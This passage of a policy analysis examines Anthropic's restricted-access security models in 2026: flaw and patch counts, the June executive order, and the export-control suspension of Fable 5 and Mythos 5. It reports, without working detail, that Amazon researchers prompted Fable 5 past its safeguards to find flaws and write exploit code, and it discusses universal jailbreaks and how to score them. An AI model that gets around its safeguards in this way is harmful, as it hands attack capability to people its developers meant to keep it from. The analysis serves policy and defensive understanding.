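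Ondrejka (2026) calls the underlying problem "access asymmetry" in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. Attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or anything else that works, while American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement and audits. Ondrejka is the technology chief of a company that sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in easier access. He also accepts the main objection to his case, that an intruder can steal a verified defender's credentials and get the same permissive model. CISA's exposed passwords show that a defensive agency can make such theft easy.

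## Measured results and security breaches of company-first access

By October 2026, Anthropic's partners, most of them companies, had reported finding well over 100,000 software flaws with Mythos models. Finding a flaw protects people only after someone repairs it, and Anthropic has published much less about repairs than about discoveries.

### How many flaws the partners found

Anthropic's first total was more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, covering about six weeks and some 50 partners. The company repeated this total in early June and published much larger numbers in October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports the October figures, which are in the last three rows of the table.

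| Number of flaws | Period | Whose findings | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | April to 22 May | About 50 partners, possibly with Anthropic's own scans | High and critical severity only |
| At least 129,000 | April to July | Partners that answered a survey | Verified flaws of any severity |
| About 5,500 | April to October | Anthropic's scans of open-source code | Flaws of any severity |
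| More than 33,000 | April to October | The two groups above combined | The part rated high or critical so far |

The apparent growth in the partners' total from 10,000 to 129,000 in two months is misleading, because the first number leaves out less serious flaws. The most comparable October figure is 33,000, but it covers a longer period and a different set of organisations. It is also unclear whether the 10,000 includes flaws Anthropic found itself, because one sentence in its May update attributes the number to the company and its partners together, and another attributes it to the partners alone. Anthropic's own scans had by then found 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical, so including them could greatly reduce the partners' share of the total.

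The count of 129,000 flaws came from a survey of a limited number of partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, puts the number at 33 organisations. The average is about 3,900 flaws per organisation, though one or two very large companies could account for most of the total.

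Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher. The programme had about 200 members by the summer, so scaling up from the 33 that answered the survey would multiply the total by about six. But those 33 may not be typical, because a company that found thousands of flaws has more reason to answer than one that never got the model working. Most members also joined in June or later, so they had at most two months to find anything by the end of July.

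The partners reported their own totals and may have counted flaws differently. If the same faulty code appears in ten products, one company might record one flaw and another ten.

Severity ratings also vary with who makes them, and the number of flaws rated serious can fall by more than a third when someone else does the rating. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for flaws that both had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

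### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

The open-source scans are the best-documented part of the work, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows the flaws after discovery. On 2 November it showed the following:

1. **Discovery.** Claude models had flagged 37,966 candidates, meaning crashes or suspected flaws that nobody had yet checked.
2. **Validation.** Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009 as real.
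3. **Disclosure.** Maintainers had received 5,087 private reports. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these directly, without the outside check.
4. **Patch.** Maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, or 12% of those reported to them.
5. **Installation.** The dashboard has no figure for this step, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code. The exploit would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would look genuine. The maintainers fixed the flaw, and Anthropic counts it as patched. But billions of devices use wolfSSL, and the device makers have to add the corrected version to their products before customers can install it.

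*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026), preserves the earliest dashboard figures. Those figures and the candidate count from Anthropic's May update allow a comparison over about five months.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
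| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, while the number awaiting one tripled. The comparison is only approximate because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings, and it stopped counting these duplicates in November.

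Critics have used a lower count of fixed flaws. The security company VulnCheck, where Garrity works, found only 217 in the ledger, the part of Anthropic's site that gives each finding its own entry. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares those 217 with all 37,966 candidates, a share of about 0.6%. The dashboard total of 629 would give 1.7%. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only after a disclosure period ends, which might explain part of the gap, but Garrity had already noted a similar mismatch in September (202 against 421).

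Either percentage is a reasonable measure of the whole effort's progress but a poor measure of how well maintainers are doing, since they can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. Also, more than half of the reported flaws in the ledger in November had been added since Garrity's count in early September, so many maintainers were probably still within the usual 90 days.

Anthropic wrote in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, and the slowest repairs are added last, so the real average is probably longer.

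### The shortage of people to check and repair

People have to check each candidate flaw, and there are too few reviewers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Several maintainers also told Anthropic in the spring that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

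On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unchecked findings to open-source projects that opt in. Maintainers don't have to wait for an outside firm to check the findings, but they must do the checking themselves. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which rules out many of the volunteer projects that most need help.

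The evidence on the quality of these reports is mixed. Professional testers assessed 97 high and critical findings from an early version of the scanner, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes encryption software that much of the internet uses, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better.

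The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. By November they had published 34 reports. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. An earlier batch of five reports from Mythos contained one real vulnerability.

Both accounts can be accurate. The scanner had rated all 97 findings serious, and they came from 48 projects, while curl is only one. The outside firms and the maintainers also apply different tests. A firm checks whether a bug is real, and Anthropic counts a confirmed bug as a true positive even if it duplicates a known problem or the maintainer will never fix it. A maintainer wants to know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in normal use and whether someone has already reported it. The dashboard's 94.2% confirmation rate therefore overstates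 the share of reports that give a maintainer something new to fix.

Garrity argues that findings lose value while they wait, because other people find and fix the same flaws. He has some direct evidence, since 18 of the flaws in the ledger had patches before Anthropic reported them. He also cites the rise in the ledger's duplicates from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings. The rise suggests that Anthropic sorted its findings poorly, which wasted maintainers' time.

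### Whether companies repaired their own code faster

If company-first access works as its defenders hope, companies should fix their own code faster than volunteers fix theirs, and some examples fit this. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. A Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Businesses using Claude Security, a code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributed that speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of going through volunteer maintainers.

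However, the Claude Security customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. Their results support giving owners good tools, but did not depend on restricted access to Mythos.

Figures for the partners as a whole are less encouraging. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches so far, against about 134,500 flaws found by the partners and Anthropic's scans combined. That is about 7%, compared with 12% for reported open-source flaws. The 7% is rough, because one patch can fix several flaws and some partners may have reported the flaws they found but not their fixes. Repair counts can also be missing for individual partners. Anthropic's update reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, but doesn't give the number fixed.

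The available totals are therefore too incomplete to show whether the partners repaired a larger share of their flaws than volunteers did.

### Whether the programme reduced risk

Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, a wider programme of help for defenders, on 8 October and wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The admission is credible because it goes against the company's interest, though Anthropic was also announcing more work to solve the problem. The statement leaves open whether risk fell a little, stayed the same or rose as other developers' models improved.

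VulnCheck, an outside company that sells information about which flaws attackers use, traced 442 CVEs (public identifiers for known flaws) to Anthropic's work. These made up about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, and VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Its business gives it experience with this kind of tracking, but also a commercial interest in the subject.

Attackers exploited two of the 442 flaws, well below the historical rate of 5 to 6%. Garrity sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the rate would also be low if the programme had worked, because attackers gain little from a flaw that defenders repaired in time. Many of the flaws are also new, and attackers may exploit some of them later. CVEs cover only part of the work, because a company that repairs its own online service often does not need to publish one.

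In the one prevented crime that Anthropic has described in some detail, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This was useful, but it did not involve finding software flaws, and it is a single case that Anthropic chose.

It is also uncertain how much Mythos added to what other models could do. Schneier denied in June that it was better than other models at finding flaws, but he gave no figures. Mozilla, by contrast, found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. However, these were different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

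### The June expansion and the risks it overlooked

On 2 June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the original 50. The White House had objected to a smaller expansion in the spring. Many of the new organisations were in industries that had few members in the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

Outsiders could not check the choices, because Anthropic declined to name the organisations or the countries. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites sources who named two security and data companies, Netskope and Rubrik, and Rubrik confirmed that it had joined. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* repeats a list of 14 countries from the *Financial Times*. All but India are wealthy, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

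Anthropic gave a figure of more than 100 million people at risk for most of these partners. This described the group and may not have been a strict requirement for joining it. But if the figure were used to decide who matters most, it would favour widely used software over systems whose failure would seriously harm a smaller number of people.

Expected harm depends on the number of people affected, the harm to each of them and the chance of an attack. Suppose an attack on a shopping service exposes the order histories of 150 million people, at one unit of harm each, and an attack on a regional water system leaves 200,000 people without safe water for a week, at 1,000 units each. The water system attack does more harm, 200 million units compared with 150 million, but only the shopping service passes a threshold of 100 million people. If the water system is also easier to break into, the threshold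 is even more misleading.

Most national systems would also fail the test, because only two of the 14 countries, India and Japan, have more than 100 million inhabitants. A health-records system that served everyone in Canada could not qualify on user numbers.

Anthropic would presumably answer that it chose many vendors because small organisations gain when their suppliers are secure. But these organisations gain only if they can install the vendors' patches. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that critical infrastructure providers find patching especially difficult. She called it a "huge, open question" how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit. Vendor patches also don't fix software that a hospital or city wrote for itself, or equipment that its owner has set up badly.

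### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The unauthorised access that Just Security reported came through one of Anthropic's own vendors. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* dates the breach to shortly after the April launch and says the users got in "through private channels". Neither account blames a Glasswing partner.

If that is right, the breach is evidence about how Anthropic secured the model more than about how companies handle access to it. The vendor would have had the same weakness if only government agencies had been in the programme. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, at the end of March. A developer that wants to limit who holds a dangerous model has to examine its own suppliers and staff as closely as its applicants.

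Security Boulevard does not report how long the unauthorised access lasted or how Anthropic responded, and the seriousness of the breach depends on both. An intruder could have learned within an hour that the model worked, but with several weeks could also have searched a great deal of software and kept a list of flaws that remained useful after Anthropic closed the account. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the dates of the access, the number of people involved, what its logs showed about their use of the model, and what it changed afterwards.

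The breach weakens the claim that a small, private programme keeps a model safe, but it does not show that agencies would keep it safer. The most similar government failures involved other kinds of secrets. CISA left credentials for its systems exposed on GitHub, apparently for about six months, and the NSA lost the exploit that criminals later used in WannaCry.

So few agencies have Mythos that even a perfect record among them would be weak evidence of good security. If five agencies each had a 30% chance of leaking the model, an alarmingly high risk, the chance that none of them leaked it would still be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With 200 recipients at the same risk, a clean record would be practically impossible. A developer would learn more by testing each applicant's security than by comparing the number of leaks in the two sectors.

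### A study that could measure the benefit

Anthropic's figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of these flaws defenders would have found and fixed without Mythos. Nor do they allow a comparison of companies with agencies, since CISA has not published its results. An independent study could fill both gaps if Anthropic expanded the programme in stages:

1. **Recruit a mixed pool.** Companies, agencies, hospitals, utilities and open-source projects would all have to meet the same security standard. The researchers would publish in advance what they planned to measure.
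2. **Assign help at random.** Within each type of organisation, a quarter would get Mythos, a quarter would get extra staff to check and repair flaws, a quarter would get both, and a quarter would get neither until six months later. Everyone could use the best model on general sale.
3. **Apply one counting rule.** Assessors who did not know which model had found a flaw would remove duplicates and rate its severity.
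4. **Follow each flaw to the end.** The researchers would record the share of flaws patched within 90 days, and the share of affected machines with the patch installed.
5. **Audit a sample.** An outside auditor with access to the confidential records could check 400 flaws chosen at random, which is enough to estimate the share fixed to within about five percentage points.

The second step matters most for public-interest defenders. If extra staff helped small organisations more than Mythos did, a developer could do more for them by paying for staff than by giving them access to the model. If the two together helped far more than either alone, a hospital given the model without extra staff would miss much of the benefit.

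Few people would want Microsoft to wait six months because of a random draw, so the developer should give the owners of the most widely used software access at once and limit the lottery and the study to other organisations. The vendors' patches would also protect organisations in the waiting group. This would rightly reduce the measured benefit of direct access, because those organisations would have had that protection anyway.

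Prevented attacks would be the hardest result to measure, because serious attacks on any one organisation are rare. If 5% of organisations without Mythos suffered a serious breach within six months, and access halved that to 2.5%, the study would need about 900 organisations with the model and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a programme of 200 is far too small. The researchers could instead record how often attackers tried to exploit flaws that the organisations had already patched, since each failed attempt is a sign that the patch blocked an attack.

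## What happened when the US government chose the recipients

Between April and July 2026, the US government took over part of Anthropic's role in deciding who gets a dangerous model. This is the best available evidence of what happens when officials make that decision, though nobody planned it as an experiment.

### The blocked expansion in April

In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so already in Project Glasswing. The White House opposed the plan. According to The Next Web, an unnamed official gave the *Wall Street Journal* two reasons: the risk of misuse, and Anthropic's lack of enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for federal users, including the NSA.

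Security Boulevard noted that the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview and the Claude Code leak gave the worry about misuse some basis. The worry about computing power was more self-interested, because the government was asking Anthropic to keep other defenders waiting so that its own service stayed fast. The shortage may have been real, since Anthropic was still assembling more capacity.

Officials appear to have relied on persuasion, and Anthropic held back for about five weeks. On 2 June it added roughly 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed adding. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. Anthropic had spent weeks working with officials on the approach behind it. The White House may have dropped its objection as part of that cooperation, but this is a guess.

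### The executive order of 2 June

The text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme that would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, including the director of CISA.
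2. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will have early access.

The order required federal agencies to set up the framework, but developers do not have to take part. Trump called the framework voluntary, set no penalty for staying out, and stated that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Broadband Breakfast was therefore wrong to report that the order "requires" a 30-day review.

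A voluntary scheme can still become hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that review windows and a "trusted partners" tier could become something companies are expected to comply with. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that a future administration could turn the same system into an approval process.

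Few agencies know more about hacking than the NSA, which is an advantage in setting the threshold. But the NSA also wants these models for its own operations. It has a reason to set the threshold low, because that would let it examine more models before anyone outside government has them.

The order was more promising for public-interest defenders than Anthropic's selection criterion. It gave CISA 30 days to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches. That could reduce the duplicate and unchecked reports that have burdened open-source maintainers. However, the order depends on available funding and creates no right that anyone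 can enforce in court.

Amy Robertson of MITRE, a defence contractor, told the same panel that thirty days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not for defenders to respond to them. If a hospital can get the model only after the government has had it, the window could bring the hospital nothing but a month's delay.

### The national security memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) aims to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

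The memorandum also weakens a developer's control over these users. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or substantially change a mission-critical AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

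One argument for trusting a recipient was that the developer could monitor it and cut off its access. Under these terms, a developer would lose much of that power over the agencies most likely to keep flaws for offensive use. The demand addresses the military's worry about losing access to a model during an operation.

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes both June documents as signs of a more cautious, custodial approach. That description fits the executive order better than the memorandum, which is mostly about getting models to the military and intelligence agencies faster.

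### Why Anthropic shut off two models for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. An administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both sources were unnamed and had an interest in their version being believed. Both accounts could be true if the testers were satisfied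 but other officials were not, or if the request to pause came after the launch.

The trouble began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards and identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called someone in the administration on Thursday 11 June, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and China.

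At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic cut off their access too. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a user in Ohio may be Canadian, and a bank with one company account may employ people from dozens of countries.

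Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes customers losing Fable 5 in the middle of automated jobs and companies hurrying to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 three days after its release. The shutdown also cut off government hackers in parts of the NSA, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

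Anthropic's other models stayed available. Partners that still had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it, and so could CISA, which had received it only days before.

### The government's security case

Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. Amazon, which has many security experts and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then told officials that someone could get past those safeguards. Anthropic couldn't promise that they would hold, and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

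Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. The government was also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Microsoft's trouble with its Chinese security partners makes it reasonable to check for such links.

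Some officials had also seen what the model could do. Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had described Mythos breaking into classified systems during testing. A US official later explained that this was an authorised test of internal networks, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026). Even so, a report of a hole in the safeguards understandably alarmed people who knew about that test.

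The technical evidence published since then mostly supports Anthropic. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 did, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was taken away. These were Anthropic's own tests, though it also reported that CAISI had examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

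Officials did not have all this evidence on 12 June, and a short pause could have been sensible without it. Suppose each day without the models does defenders 1 unit of harm, and leaving a serious hole open would do 200 units. A three-day pause to test the report is worthwhile if the chance that the hole is serious is above 1.5%. Extending the pause by another 15 days would require a chance above 7.5%. By then, Anthropic's tests, at least, suggested that the hole was not serious. The figures are illustrative, but they show how an order can be reasonable on the first day and much harder to defend two weeks later.

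The breadth of the order is harder to justify. Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but that has little bearing on Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. A British hospital engineer therefore came under the same ban as a Russian spy. Lawyers also disagreed about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

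Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can discover it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same work. It might score high on the last, since Anthropic said the method it believed led to the order was little more than asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. A shared scale could have given officials a reason to act or to wait, but the companies drafting this one would also be subject to it.

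### Who drew up the list of trusted partners

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again. Annex A of the letter listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed blocked.

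Lutnick approved the list, but it is not publicly known who compiled it. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the next day that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations or its criteria for choosing them. Anthropic gave the only description of the group, saying the organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure", though a source told Reuters that many were Fortune 500 companies.

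Anthropic may have supplied most of the names. It said it was restoring access for the approved organisations, which suggests that many were already among the 200 or so in Glasswing. If the government started from Anthropic's list and removed the foreign members, it was vetoing some of Anthropic's choices more than making its own. That would also explain why its list seems so similar to Anthropic's, with big companies prominent and no sign of the rural hospitals and local utilities mentioned in Trump's order.

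Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time and to bring back the licence requirement, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. An approved organisation therefore could not be sure it would still have the model the following week.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. This order makes sense if the government was mainly worried about strangers getting past those safeguards, because a model needs fewer of them when only known organisations can use it.

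### How the restrictions ended

Several parts of government had to agree before Fable 5 could return. By 27 June most had decided it was safe, but the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved its return, according to Axios. The Pentagon therefore had a say in when Anthropic could sell its main product while the two were in court against each other.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after the original order according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to other American and foreign partners. Without the licence requirement, this coordination was voluntary, at least formally, but ENISA was still waiting for access well into the summer.

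Anthropic's only publicly known technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, trained to block Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more of ordinary developers' harmless coding and debugging requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work with official testers, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

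None of these commitments deals with foreign nationals, the subject of the original order. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent their access. Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had said he did not intend to create a preclearance requirement.

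### Comparing the two gatekeepers

| | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Eight weeks from launch to the first large expansion | Cut off access in hours; partial return after 14 days, controls lifted after 18 |
| Stated reasons | A short criterion, with most recipients unnamed | Fear of foreign military intelligence, with no published criteria for the approved list |
| Consistency | Doubted in early June that any developer's safeguards were strong enough, then released Fable 5 a week later | Reportedly approved Fable 5, then blocked it three days after release |
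| Allies | Partners in more than 15 countries | Barred all foreign nationals, then approved an American list |
| Conflict of interest | Recipients are customers, and investors reward growth | In court with Anthropic, and a user of its models |
| Chance of review | No outside appeal | Courts, in principle |

The government stopped access faster than it restored it. Commerce's spokesman was proud of resolving the matter "in just two weeks", which is quick for a government. Officials and Anthropic's engineers met almost every day, but the talks also depended on personal relations. Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped to calm the dispute. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction. A smaller company whose chief executive could not reach the Commerce Secretary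 might have waited much longer.

Neither Anthropic nor the government gave much explanation for its decisions. Anthropic offered only its short criterion for Glasswing. The government's original letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

The government's inconsistency is easier to document. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) notes that the military was using more of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* similarly criticizes the administration for bypassing its own voluntary framework in June, ten days after announcing it. Some of this inconsistency arises because the government has many agencies with different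 jobs. Anthropic has less excuse because it is one company. It had already spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards when it doubted that any developer's safeguards were strong enough.

Allies fared worse when the government chose the recipients. The order made no exception for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had just helped test Fable 5. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. The two sides discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for close allies around the G7 summit in June, according to the *Financial Times* report summarised by AI Directory. A European hospital would have lost access whatever the reason for the order, but Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, cautions against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and allows that the security concern may have been legitimate.

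Both Anthropic and the government had conflicts of interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $900 billion, and its early recipients were also its customers. The government was also Anthropic's customer, as well as its opponent in court. Amazon, whose report set off the order, is Anthropic's partner and reseller but also builds its own AI models. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, objected that within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, the government disabled a model it had already reviewed. Amazon may have acted in good faith, but a government that responds so quickly to one company's complaint gives others a reason to complain about their competitors. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, feared that companies would start "competing for political favors".

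In principle, people can challenge a government decision in court, but not Anthropic's choice of partners. One company sued over the June order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

### What the suspension cost defenders

More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that defenders were running out of time before attackers made full use of such models, and that the restriction left them less. She also expected that broad limits on foreign nationals would split security teams and push people towards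 less visible workarounds.

The loss was real but probably smaller than the letter implies. Fable 5 sent cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Suspending Fable 5 therefore disrupted general programming, including some repair work, much more than it disrupted the search for flaws. Mythos 5 was the better tool for defenders, but only a few partners had it, and they had it for only three days.

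Eighteen days is about 5 to 10% of the 6 to 12 month head start Anthropic expected. Many defenders already had more suspected flaws than they could check or repair, so a pause in finding new ones would have done them little harm for a while. The harm was greater for partners who used Mythos to write patches and for foreign partners who waited longer.

A more lasting harm may be the loss of developers' cooperation. A cyber lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would volunteer for testing if the government could pass a model and then withdraw it anyway. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* raises the related worry that uncertainty will waste the chance to harden American networks. Anthropic offered the government more access than before, but it did so while the government was holding back its newest product,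 so the offer is weak evidence of what developers would do freely.

### How far one dispute can support a general conclusion

Anthropic was an unusual developer for this government to regulate because the two had been fighting since February. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". It is impossible to tell how much of the June order came from concern about security and how much from the dispute.

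OpenAI's experience suggests that the dispute was only part of the explanation. On 26 June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI had no comparable public feud with the Pentagon, so officials evidently wanted a say in who received powerful models, whichever company made them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but wrote that he did not like "the government picking the customers".

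The government still treated the two companies differently. It sent OpenAI a request before release and Anthropic an order with penalties after release. Hostility could explain the difference, but so could timing, because Fable 5 was already publicly available. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

The episode suggests that moving the choice to elected officials is not enough to make it fair or open. The government had democratic authority that Anthropic lacks, but it still approved a list without publishing the criteria. Much of this happened because the government was improvising. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used this emergency power over new technology. Commerce also applied rules written for goods and source code to a service that people reach through the internet.

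A civilian regulator working under a statute, with published criteria, deadlines and appeals, might behave very differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for a settled process instead of case-by-case decisions. These events did not test even the voluntary framework in Trump's order, because agencies had until 1 August to design it, a month after Fable 5 came back.

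## Who answers for an access decision

Suppose Anthropic turns down one hospital's request for Mythos, and a government order takes the model away from another hospital. Neither can then use it to find flaws in its systems. The first can apply again or complain in public. The second can also ask a member of Congress for help, request government records or sue, though secrecy and legal exemptions weaken all three options.

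### What accountability requires

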